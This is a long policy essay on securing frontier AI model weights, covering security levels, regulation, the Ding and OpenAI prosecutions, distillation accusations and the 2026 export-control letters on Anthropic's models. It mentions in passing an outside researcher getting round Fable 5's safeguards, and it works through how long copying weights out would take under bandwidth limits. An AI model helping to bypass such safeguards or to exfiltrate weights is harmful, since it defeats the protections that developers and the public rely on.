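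The Chinese developer Zhipu signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in 2024. Signatories promised to invest in cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards for unreleased weights, but they did not specify which kinds of attackers the safeguards should stop or who would check compliance. Zhipu publishes the weights of many of its models, so the promise covers only the models whose weights it has not released.

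The public cannot compare any of these promises with the companies' actual security. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, a leader of the SL5 Task Force said that laboratories' current levels are "not publicly stated anywhere". The speaker also said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops, which would fail even SL2.

### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

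Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. A company can show that it complies by following the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's code of practice, published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined, but a company that doesn't sign must show the Commission that it complies in some other way. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

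Under the code, a company must set a "security goal" naming the attackers it intends to stop, which must include outsiders not backed by a state, insiders, and any other attackers it expects. It must then choose measures that meet this goal, such as encrypting the weights, limiting who can reach them and having outsiders test the defences. It can substitute other measures if it explains why they work as well. The duty doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public, which is sensible because a thief would gain nothing by stealing it.

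The code does not require SL4 or name any foreign state. A company could argue that it doesn't expect a top-priority state operation, and the regulator would then need intelligence about foreign spies to dispute that. A drafter who wants the rule to cover states should say so in the text and name the class of attacker.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation, including a failure to follow the framework. But a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less. If frameworks get vaguer after such a law takes effect, this is probably why.

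US federal guidance is less specific. In December 2025 NIST published a draft Cyber AI Profile, which applies its general cybersecurity framework to AI. Covington's *NIST publishes preliminary draft of cybersecurity framework profile for artificial intelligence* (2025) describes the profile's outcomes as flexible enough for a wide range of organisations. Farmer and Abutouq write in *Cyber AI Profiles* that it gives companies reference points for what to expect of their vendors but doesn't define "AI". Such flexible guidance suits a hospital that buys a chatbot, but it is less useful for a company guarding weights from a state, because organisations left to set their own requirements can, RAND warns, reach very different ideas of what is secure.

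The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models, is also part of NIST. Its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, advised developers in a draft guide to assess the risk of theft before building a model that would be dangerous if stolen. Nevo wants CAISI to do more, including helping companies control access and running test sites where experts try to break AI hardware.

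Government contracts can make such guidance binding without a new law. RAND's SL3 includes NIST's rules for sensitive unclassified information (SP 800-171), which US defence contracts impose on suppliers. A contractor that knowingly lies about its security to get paid can owe three times the government's losses under the False Claims Act. An export licence for chips can also require security measures at the foreign data centre that receives them. These requirements don't bind developers that need neither a government contract nor an export licence.

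Insurers could require a developer to meet a security level before covering it, but they have little experience of weight theft on which to base a price. Many cyber policies also exclude some attacks by states, so those insurers have no reason to insist on defences against the excluded attacks.

A court can also adopt a standard after the fact, when it decides whether a company took reasonable care. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios and missed the weather warnings. Most tugs didn't carry radios, but the US appeals court still held the owners responsible, because a whole industry can lag behind what is prudent. A victim could likewise cite RAND's levels to argue that a developer was negligent, even if its security was no worse than its rivals'.

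Under all of these routes, a company can have excellent paperwork and poor security, especially if auditors read its policies but never try to steal the weights. Having no known breaches is also weak evidence of security. RAND found that most advanced intrusions go on for years before anyone discovers them, and many national-security experts told its researchers that the public never hears about the vast majority of top-level state attacks. It would be better to require regular simulated thefts by skilled outsiders, with the results going to the regulator as well as the company.

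### A developer at SL3 with weights that a state wants

Suppose a developer that fully meets SL3 trains a model that is exceptionally good at finding software flaws, and a foreign intelligence service wants to steal it. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each run more than a hundred standard operations a year. If the service made twenty independent attempts, each with a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

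SL4 should defeat most of these attempts. The service would then have to use one of its few top-priority operations, which might well succeed, but it couldn't run one against every company it was interested in. This seems to me the strongest argument for SL4, and it holds even if some attacks succeed.

RAND describes the burden of SL4 in terms of lost productivity rather than money. One example is the hardware limit on outgoing data. If the weights take up two terabytes and the limit is one megabyte a second, copying them out would take 23 days of continuous transfer, which gives the security team time to notice. At four bytes per token, the same connection could carry about 250,000 tokens of text a second, which is plenty for a research team but too little for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. The developer could add more machines, each with its own limit, but each would hold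 a copy of the weights. A thief who controlled ten of them could copy a different part from each and finish in just over two days. RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some thought they would barely affect legitimate use, while others thought they would badly disrupt it without stopping thieves.

Some of RAND's experts insisted that model weights couldn't be secure unless the number of people authorised to access them was cut to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Better software can ease the conflict between security and research by letting researchers run experiments on a model without being able to copy it. Under the SL5 draft, anyone entering the most sensitive areas without an escort would need the highest of five levels of vetting and would have to work in pairs. The developer would lose some researchers who don't want their friends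 to be interviewed or their activities to be restricted after they leave.

SL5 would be far more expensive. Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars, more than a hundred times what GPT-4 reportedly cost to train, though they would hold many models. They would probably also slow training. Companies increasingly want to spread a training run over several sites, but Thiergart and colleagues concede that this may be infeasible if large transfers between enclaves have to be carried on encrypted drives.

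A cheaper option is to build a small isolated facility that can run a finished model but not train one. Nevo suggests such pilot sites partly as an emergency place to keep models that turn out to be dangerous after training. But the developer in this example trained its model at SL3, so the intelligence service may already have a copy, and moving the weights afterwards protects only against later theft.

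The developer should therefore choose the security level before training, based on the capabilities it expects the model to have. If it expects a state to make stealing the model a top priority, it has to either reach at least SL4 before training and accept some remaining risk, or delay. Nevo thinks the market won't produce enough security because a competitor might not delay and because much of the harm from a theft falls on people other than the company. A binding rule for all the leading developers would address both problems domestically, but it wouldn't bind foreign competitors.

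### Whether to ask the state for help

Few people who have studied SL5 think a company could reach it alone. RAND expected that a company would need help from the national security community. The 2025 set of proposals *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* expects companies to need help from their countries' intelligence agencies at the upper end of SL4 as well as at SL5. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting of staff is enough for SL5 or companies will need government involvement, for example through classified contracts or new legal powers.

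*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also proposes making security requirements stricter and more formal as the risks grow.

The objection is that a state that helps guard the weights may also be able to take them, but this depends on the kind of help. An agency can warn a company about a planned attack, or check whether a job applicant works for a foreign service, without having access to the model. Under Nevo's much more extensive plan, the government would own the SL5 data centres, and partnerships with companies would operate them. The NSA, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command would attack important AI systems every quarter as an exercise, sometimes using insiders' credentials. These exercises would be the most realistic test available, but they would also teach the three agencies how to access the weights.

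A company can limit this by keeping the encryption keys itself, letting the agencies attack a dummy file of the same size, and requiring its own staff to be present whenever officials enter. These precautions would work against a curious official or an agency exceeding its authority, but not against a government determined to have the model, which can pass a law or send armed officers. RAND lists military takeover among the ways weights could be stolen, and warns that weights are much harder to secure in countries whose intelligence services use state power at home.

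Refusing all government help doesn't protect a developer from its own government, which can seize weights more easily from an SL3 company than from an SL5 one. It also leaves the weights more exposed to foreign states. A developer in a country with working courts should probably accept warnings and vetting now, but accept government-owned buildings only under a law that specifies who may use the models inside them and for what.

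## Prosecuting the theft and copying of AI models

When security fails, prosecutors have to find a law that fits what the thief did. An employee may copy files they are allowed to read, or an intruder may break into the network and steal the model's weights. A customer may pay for a model's answers and use them to train a competing model. American law clearly treats the employee and the intruder as criminals, but the customer may only have broken a contract.

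### Which law fits which kind of taking

The main law against an employee who steals a model is the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, which contains two offences. Section 1832 covers ordinary theft of trade secrets and carries up to ten years in prison. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant knowingly took a trade secret without permission, meant to benefit someone other than its owner, and knew or intended that the owner would be harmed. A trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner has taken reasonable measures to protect. Model weights on a guarded server should easily qualify, but weights that researchers keep on their own laptops might not, so a prosecution could fail because the developer's security was poor.

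Section 1831 covers economic espionage and carries up to 15 years in prison. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, its agent or a "foreign instrumentality", but they don't have to prove harm to the owner. An instrumentality is a body that a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors or dominates. A private company doesn't count merely because it is Chinese.

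The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is much more useful against intruders than against employees. It forbids people to obtain information from a computer they have no authority to use, whether or not the information is a trade secret. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer took money to look up a licence plate in a database that his job allowed him to search. The Supreme Court held that he had not broken the Act, because it concerns which files people may open, not why they open them. An engineer who copies weights from a folder they work in every day probably does not break it either.

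A provider can close the accounts of a customer who distils its model and sue for breach of its terms. Prosecutors might charge wire fraud if the customer lied about their identity or location. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a contractor's fraud conviction even though the state got the painting work it had paid for. The contractor had won the work by falsely claiming to buy supplies from a disadvantaged business. A distiller who pays full price under a false name looks somewhat similar, but prosecutors would still have to persuade a court that a model's answers are property.

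China's criminal law covers a broader range of beneficiaries. Article 219-1, which took effect in 2021, punishes anyone who steals trade secrets for an organisation or person outside China, including a private company. The basic maximum sentence is five years, with longer sentences in serious cases. According to The Record's *Chinese prosecutors raise alarm about growth of domestic IP theft*, a senior prosecutor counted more than 1,200 trade-secret cases from 2021 through 2024 and 232 in the first eleven months of 2025. He described enforcement as increasing, but the average was roughly 300 cases a year through 2024, and the annual rate in 2025 was about 250. Most of these cases may also not involve foreigners.

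An American version of Article 219-1 would have spared prosecutors the element that they failed to prove in their most important AI case.

### The Linwei Ding case

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer working on its data centres. In spring 2022 he began copying text from confidential documents into the notes application on his work laptop, then turning the notes into PDFs and uploading them to his personal cloud account. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* puts the government's total by spring 2023 at 1,255 documents, or an estimated 14,000 pages. The more common figure of over 2,000 pages comes from the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* and seems to cover only the pages that contained trade secrets.

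The files Ding took described Google's own AI chips, its custom network card, and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. He did not take any model weights. The files could help a rival train many models, but the rival would still need to build the supercomputer and do the training.

By June 2022 he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and by early 2023 he was founding his own company, Zhisuan. He told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that prosecutors also said an intern used his Google identification card to make him appear to be at the office while he was in China promoting Zhisuan. In late 2023 he applied to a government "talent plan" in Shanghai, promising to help China match international computing infrastructure.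 That December, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

A grand jury indicted Ding in March 2024. A second indictment in February 2025 divided the secrets into seven categories and charged each one twice, as theft and as economic espionage. Ding's lawyers argued that espionage required a foreign government to have sponsored the theft. Judge Vince Chhabria disagreed because the text of section 1831 requires no contact with a government, Courthouse News reported. The jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts in January 2026, after an eleven-day trial.

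In August Chhabria threw out the seven espionage convictions and kept the seven for theft, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The uploads ended in April 2023, but the evidence that Ding wanted to work with Chinese state bodies came mostly from that September and October. Chhabria thought no reasonable jury could be sure from this later evidence what Ding intended in April. He also found no indication that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

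Prosecutors replied that the December download, made after the talent-plan application, was part of the same crime. But they hadn't argued to the jury that the download was itself a theft. Ding's lawyer said prosecutors could have fixed this at trial "with a few sentences". He was probably right, since section 1831 lists downloading among the acts it punishes. In the next case, prosecutors should charge each later act of copying separately, using whatever evidence of intent existed by the time of that act.

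That won't help if the evidence is weak throughout. A founder who hopes to sell to everyone, including the state, may not have thought much about whether the state will benefit. Adams and Brown (2026), in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage*, note that a defendant's ineptitude can also undermine the proof.

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than twelve months in prison and two years of supervised release. Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology* reports that he must also pay a $25,000 fine and more than $189,000 in restitution. The prison term is far below the ten-year maximum, but NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the standard range was zero to six months and that the judge thought that range too low. American sentences for theft depend heavily on the victim's financial loss, which is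 hard to calculate when the victim still has its files.

The Justice Department is appealing the acquittal, and if it wins, the appeals court can restore the jury's verdict without another trial. Ding is appealing his theft convictions, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

### The recording device at OpenAI

In another case, which has not yet gone to trial, prosecutors chose a charge that requires them to prove less. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) alleges that Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at the company, hid it there. He is charged with intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison.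 For this charge, prosecutors don't have to show that the conversations contained trade secrets or that anyone abroad benefited.

Alfozan has pleaded not guilty and denies stealing secrets for Saudi Arabia. In a November filing, prosecutors said they had found dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings on his computer, many discussing possible trade secrets. They also said he had often communicated with people affiliated with the Saudi government, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026). But the previous week they had said they knew of no evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent. The judge who ordered his release on a $1 million bond said, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi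 engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. The court has set his trial for 20 January.

OpenAI said it had found no sign that a former engineer arrested by the FBI had improperly accessed or extracted weights, source code or customer data, according to The AZB's *FBI Arrests Former OpenAI Engineer Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device*.

### Proving that someone stole the weights

No government or company has publicly confirmed the theft of a leading closed model's weights. Less valuable models have leaked, such as Meta's LLaMA. In January 2024 the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a compressed copy of an older model. RAND warns that the public rarely hears of successful state attacks, so the lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that no one has stolen a leading model.

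If investigators obtained a suspect file, they could probably prove it was a copy. Separate training runs produce different weights even when developers use the same method, so a close match across billions of weights is almost impossible to explain innocently. Further training changes the weights but usually leaves much of the pattern intact. Mistral had also watermarked the copy that leaked, and a watermark can help show who received a copy.

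Investigators cannot make this comparison if the thief keeps the file on a private server. If the thief offers the model to customers, investigators can only send it questions and look for answers that resemble the original's. But similar answers could also come from distillation, which may not be a crime.

### What the distillation figures measure

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), it accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which a keen legitimate customer could easily reach, so a provider has to look for accounts that behave alike as well as for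 heavy users.

Anthropic could count the accounts and exchanges because both were on its systems. It had to infer who controlled the accounts from internet addresses, technical details of the requests and information from other companies. That may be good evidence, but outsiders can't check it without the logs.

The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much the answers helped, which also has to be inferred. The Shanghai researchers who distilled o1 used only 10,750 training examples. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges could have been more useful than MiniMax's 13 million if DeepSeek chose its questions well, or they could have made hardly any difference.

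American officials then made the same accusation. In April Michael Kratsios of the White House spoke of "industrial-scale" campaigns, and the State Department raised the conduct of DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax with foreign governments, according to Collins's *Extraction and distillation*. On 8 September US security agencies named six Chinese companies. IIPLA's *U.S. Officials Accuse Chinese AI Firms of Systematic Theft* lists DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba among the six, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX among the companies whose models the six allegedly copied.

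The agencies also judged that the Chinese government was probably aware of the copying. Even if it was, this wouldn't prove economic espionage, because Section 1831 depends on whether the thief knew or intended that the theft would benefit a government. A government may be aware of copying that a company does for its own profit.

Beijing rejects the accusations. In July its commerce ministry said that the American threats of sanctions lacked "factual and legal grounds" and were a form of "AI hegemony", according to Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop threatening sanctions against Chinese AI firms*. In its 2025 *Nature* paper on the R1 model, DeepSeek responded to an earlier accusation from OpenAI by denying that it had deliberately trained the underlying model on OpenAI's answers, but it acknowledged that the model might have learned from some that were already on web pages. Such an explanation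 is difficult to disprove from the model alone, because a Chinese model that identifies itself as Claude may have trained on millions of purchased answers or on conversations that Claude's users posted online.

### Whether copying answers is theft

Trade-secret law is poorly suited to distillation because the provider gives customers the model's outputs. OpenAI's terms give customers ownership of those outputs but forbid using them to develop competing models. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, which lets trade-secret owners sue in federal court, also explicitly permits reverse engineering.

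The best precedent for the providers is probably *Compulife v. Newman* (2020). Compulife kept a secret database of life-insurance rates and let the public request individual quotes for free. A hacker working for its competitors used a program to collect more than 43 million quotes. A federal appeals court held that this could be theft of a trade secret, even though anyone could request any single quote. A provider could similarly argue that 16 million exchanges with a model reveal something secret about it that one exchange doesn't.

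But Compulife's competitors had rebuilt part of the database itself, whereas a student model doesn't contain its teacher's weights. *Compulife* was also a civil case. In a criminal case, a prosecutor would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the copying was theft and that a defendant in Beijing knew it was. That knowledge would be hard to prove because American lawyers still disagree about whether such copying is theft.

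American developers are also in an awkward position to complain about copying, because they trained their own models on other people's writing, often without permission. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The judge had earlier ruled that training a model on lawfully bought books was fair use, and a company accused of distilling Claude could make a similar argument. This history makes it harder to persuade other governments that distillation is a serious wrong, though it doesn't excuse stealing weights.

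These laws also don't distinguish between commercial and malevolent copying. Ding apparently wanted to run a successful company, and most of the accused Chinese developers sell chatbots and coding tools. A thief who planned to use a stolen model to attack hospitals would face only the same theft charge, unless the attacks themselves broke another law. Legislators could add a heavier offence for taking a model knowing that someone will use it to cause serious harm. This would single out the people most worth imprisoning, but prosecutors would again have to prove what the thief knew at the time of the theft, which they couldn't do with Ding.

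### Sanctions without a trial

Many of the people responsible will never enter an American courtroom. In 2014 the Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and none of them has stood trial. Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer who tried to steal aircraft-engine secrets, was an exception. Police arrested him in Belgium in 2018, and an American judge later sentenced him to 20 years in prison. But this was possible only because he left China for a country that would extradite him, and other spies are presumably now warier of such trips.

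Foley & Lardner's *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The First Use of Economic Sanctions* describes sanctions as a way around this problem. The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which became law in January 2023, lets the US government sanction foreigners who knowingly engage in, or benefit from, significant theft of American trade secrets. King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that the government first used the act in February 2026, against a Russian broker and two companies.

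On 19 October the State Department used it against Zhisuan, the start-up programme MiraclePlus and three companies linked to MiraclePlus. The department doesn't have to prove a benefit to the Chinese government, so Ding's acquittal on the espionage counts did not prevent the sanctions. It said that MiraclePlus had bought a stake in Zhisuan. MiraclePlus denied investing and said it had received no warning, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. A prosecutor would have had to prove the investment before any punishment. Beijing called the sanctions "egregious" and promised unspecified "necessary measures" in return, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

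These sanctions concerned Ding's files. None of the three developers Anthropic named appears to have been sanctioned for distillation, despite the Treasury Secretary's threat in July. Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary went on the Entity List in November, but the listing did not require a court to find that anyone had copied a model.

The 2023 Act covers only trade secrets, so officials who used it against distillation would have to claim that the answers a company bought from a model reveal a trade secret. H.R. 8283, a House bill, would have the government identify and sanction foreign companies that copy American models. Such a law needs a definition that separates a copying campaign from a legitimate customer's heavy use. It should also give an accused company a way to contest the evidence, because a provider that reports a foreign rival has a commercial interest in seeing that rival sanctioned.

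### How long a prosecution takes

The Ding case shows how slowly prosecution moves even when the defendant lives in California, his employer cooperates and the files are in his own cloud account.

| Date | Step in the Ding case | Months since the first upload | Newest main OpenAI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | Uploads begin | 0 | GPT-3 |
| April 2023 | Uploads end | 11 | GPT-4 |
| December 2023 | Download to his own computer | 19 | GPT-4 |
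| March 2024 | First indictment | 22 | GPT-4 |
| February 2025 | Second indictment adds economic espionage | 33 | GPT-4.5 |
| January 2026 | Conviction on 14 counts | 44 | GPT-5 series |
| August 2026 | Acquittal on seven espionage counts | 51 | GPT-5 series |
| September 2026 | Sentence for theft | 52 | GPT-6 Astra |
| October 2026 | Sanctions on Zhisuan and its alleged backers | 53 | GPT-6 Astra |

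Suppose Ding had instead taken the weights of a leading model in April 2023. If better methods kept halving the computing needed to train an equally good model every eight months, the requirement would have halved five times in the 40 months before his sentence, to about a thirty-second of the original. The stolen model would have lost most of its commercial value by then, though it could still be dangerous if it was good at designing weapons. Chip designs and data-centre software probably lose value more slowly.

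Even a slow conviction can deter other engineers, particularly those who want to stay in the United States, but it can't get the model back. In extraordinary cases, the Defend Trade Secrets Act lets a judge order the seizure of stolen files without first warning the thief. This can happen within days and would work for a laptop in California, but an American judge cannot seize a copy on a server in Shanghai.

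## Export controls on models and on access to them

Courts can't bring a model back once it is abroad, so the US government also tries to stop models from leaving the country. An export control makes it illegal to send certain things to certain people without a licence. It mainly binds the seller, who is usually in the country and has something to lose, so it can help even when the buyer is a foreign intelligence service that will never obey a court.

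### How the control works on ordinary goods

Suppose a company in Ohio wants to sell a machine tool abroad. It looks the tool up on the Commerce Control List, which gives each controlled item a code, and checks whether items with that code need a licence for the buyer's country. An unlisted tool may also need a licence if the buyer is on the Entity List, or if the company knows the tool will help make missiles. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) grants or refuses the licence. Anyone who wilfully exports without a required licence risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation and up to 20 years in prison. BIS can also impose a civil penalty of roughly $375,000 or twice the value of the sale, whichever is higher, without proving intent.

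BIS can tell one company, often in private, that it now needs a licence for a particular item or customer. It does this by sending an "is informed" letter, without having to change the list first. This is quick, which matters if a dangerous shipment is about to leave.

Software and technical information can be controlled items too. Showing controlled technology to a "foreign person" inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Permanent residents are not foreign persons under these rules, so the restriction applies to a Canadian engineer on a work visa in California but not to a Chinese citizen with a green card.

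Export controls suit goods such as machine tools, which cross a border once. A hosted model stays on its server, and only the users' questions and the model's answers cross the border. The export could be the weights, the answers or the use of the model's abilities, and the law treats each differently.

### The control on closed weights

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was mostly about chips, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also used it to try to control exports of the weights of "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* explains that the new control list entry, 4E091, applied to models trained with at least 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. BIS didn't think any model met the conditions at the time.

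A company would have needed a licence to send such weights to any country. BIS would normally have refused it, except for exports to 18 favoured countries. Even there, a buyer would have faced refusal if its ultimate parent was based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also covered weights that foreign developers trained on chips subject to American export rules.

The entry did not cover published weights, or closed models trained with less computing than the largest published one. Whenever someone released a larger open-weight model, the entry therefore covered fewer closed ones. It also left out closed models that companies made by adapting published ones, as long as the extra training used no more than 10^25 operations or 10% of the training total, whichever was higher. For example, if a developer published a model trained with 4 × 10^26 operations and a company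 used another 3 × 10^25 to teach it to break into hospital networks, the company could have sent the result to a buyer in any country without a licence under this entry. This gap is serious because adapting an existing model is the cheapest way to build deliberately harmful AI.

In May 2025, BIS announced a plan to rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and told its officials not to enforce it in the meantime. Some sources describe this as a rescission and others as only a halt to enforcement. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes it accurately, despite the title. BIS formally rescinded the rule in an interim final rule that was mainly about renting out chips, published and effective on 19 November 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91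 FR 74970)*, gives the Federal Register citation. The control on model weights was probably removed with the rest of the rule, but anyone about to send weights abroad ought to check the current list for entry 4E091.

### The June 2026 letter

On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about two new models. Mythos 5 was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Fable 5 was a version of it that Anthropic had blocked from doing cybersecurity work. Anthropic now needed a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". According to a Bloomberg report in Business Standard, Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary.

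The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic said it couldn't block only foreign persons at such short notice, so that evening it switched both models off for everyone. This is plausible, because an IP address suggests where a user is but not their citizenship or whether they have a green card. Checking every customer's documents would take weeks, and a spy with forged papers might still get through.

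People still disagree about what prompted the letter. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) traces it to an Amazon researcher who found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive then reported the finding to officials. Anthropic called it a narrow problem and said that models already on the market could do the same things. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) adds that a security researcher who saw the work described it as defensive. It also mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might distil it. Anthropic said the government had never raised this concern.

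NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access* notes that the government was also in court with Anthropic at the time, over the company's refusal to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. That doesn't show that the letter was retaliation, but retaliation is hard to rule out when an order gives no reasons. A short statement of the threat, without the technical details, would have helped.

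On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter that let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and its own foreign employees without a licence. The partners included American organisations that run critical infrastructure. The letter did not exempt Fable 5, which is odd because Fable 5 was the version with cybersecurity work blocked. On the same day, another developer said it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners at the government's request. The government achieved this without a licence requirement, though the developer presumably knew about the one imposed on Anthropic.

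The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. The controls kept foreign spies from using the hosted models, but they also blocked foreign companies and security teams that wanted to find flaws in their own systems before the spies did. They would not have stopped a spy who had already stolen the weights from running the models.

### Whether access is an export

Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The first, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

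The most damaging objection is that BIS itself said, in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, that letting someone use software over the internet is not an export if they don't receive the software or the technology behind it. Cloud companies had built their businesses around these opinions. Lawyers from Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, point out that the opinions were still on BIS's website when Lutnick sent his letter.

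Commerce also had to show that customers received "technology", which the regulations define as information required to develop, produce or use another item. The first letter didn't name any such item. Mayer Brown's lawyers think this would be the first time Commerce had treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* focuses on the word "release". A deemed export happens only if someone releases technology or source code to a foreign person, and BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access to technology doesn't count as a release, because it reveals nothing. Fable's customers see its answers but never its weights or architecture. Anthropic engineers may work directly with the weights, so the letter had a stronger legal basis for Anthropic's foreign employees than for its customers.

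The second legal ground concerns the intelligence services of named countries, but the order required all foreigners to get a licence on the same terms, whatever their country or job.

### The government's best reply

The practical case for the letter is stronger than the legal one. Hoefer contrasts two tests for when to control a model. The first is whether the model adds much to what an adversary can already get elsewhere, and the second is only whether it has a dangerous ability. Anthropic's defence relied on the first. But nobody can call an ability back once it has spread, so a government that waits for proof that a model is new and dangerous may get it too late. If officials honestly believed that strangers could use Fable 5 to attack power stations, a sudden shutdown followed by an apology was a reasonable choice.

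The government can also defend the worldwide scope. The rule on military intelligence covers the risk of diversion, and a spy agency can open an account in Toronto as easily as in Moscow. If Anthropic couldn't tell who its customers were, any account might have belonged to the agency. This is a decent argument for a short emergency order, but it gets weaker with each week the company has to check its customers.

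On the first ground, the statute does list notifying a person that they need a licence as an example of an interim control. But this power applies to technologies that federal agencies have identified through a process with public comment, so Commerce would have had to show that models like these had gone through that process.

Commerce could argue that access to a model amounts to "release" because customers who distil the model extract its abilities. *Harvard Law Review* counters with a comparison to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes, with a lot of work, reconstruct a program's human-readable source code from the compiled version that a computer runs. Even so, under the regulations, giving the compiled version to a foreign national in the United States is not a deemed export. A model's answers reveal even less about its weights than compiled code reveals about its source code,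 so it would be strange to treat them more strictly.

A better theory, which *Harvard Law Review* credits to the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, is that an individual answer could be controlled technology. If a model tells a foreign customer how to make a controlled missile part, the provider has arguably exported the instructions, as if it had emailed them. But this theory supports a ban on particular answers, while the order covered whole models, including harmless uses such as homework help.

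A narrower order would have been much easier to defend. Commerce could have named the ability it was worried about, limited the order to customers linked to the countries in the rule, and had it expire after perhaps 30 days. Mayer Brown's lawyers suggest that BIS could also publish the technical features it is concerned about, using a holding category on the control list for items it hasn't yet classified. Hoefer notes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests leading models before release, but no published standard connects the test results to restrictions. Without such a standard, companies will have to learn the rules from leaked letters.

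### The lawsuit and the bill

No court decided whether the June letter was lawful. Legion LegalTech, a California company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June in the federal court in Washington. Some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada, and Legion said that losing Fable 5 was an "existential" harm, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. It asked the court to cancel the directive, arguing partly that Commerce had exceeded its powers. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that Legion had voluntarily dropped its claims, so the case set no precedent.

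The next plaintiff could easily have the same problem, because a government that expects to lose can withdraw its letter before the judge rules and send another later. Congress also exempted Commerce's export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to challenge a federal agency. A plaintiff would have to argue that Commerce acted entirely outside its powers or broke the Constitution, which is harder than showing it acted unreasonably.

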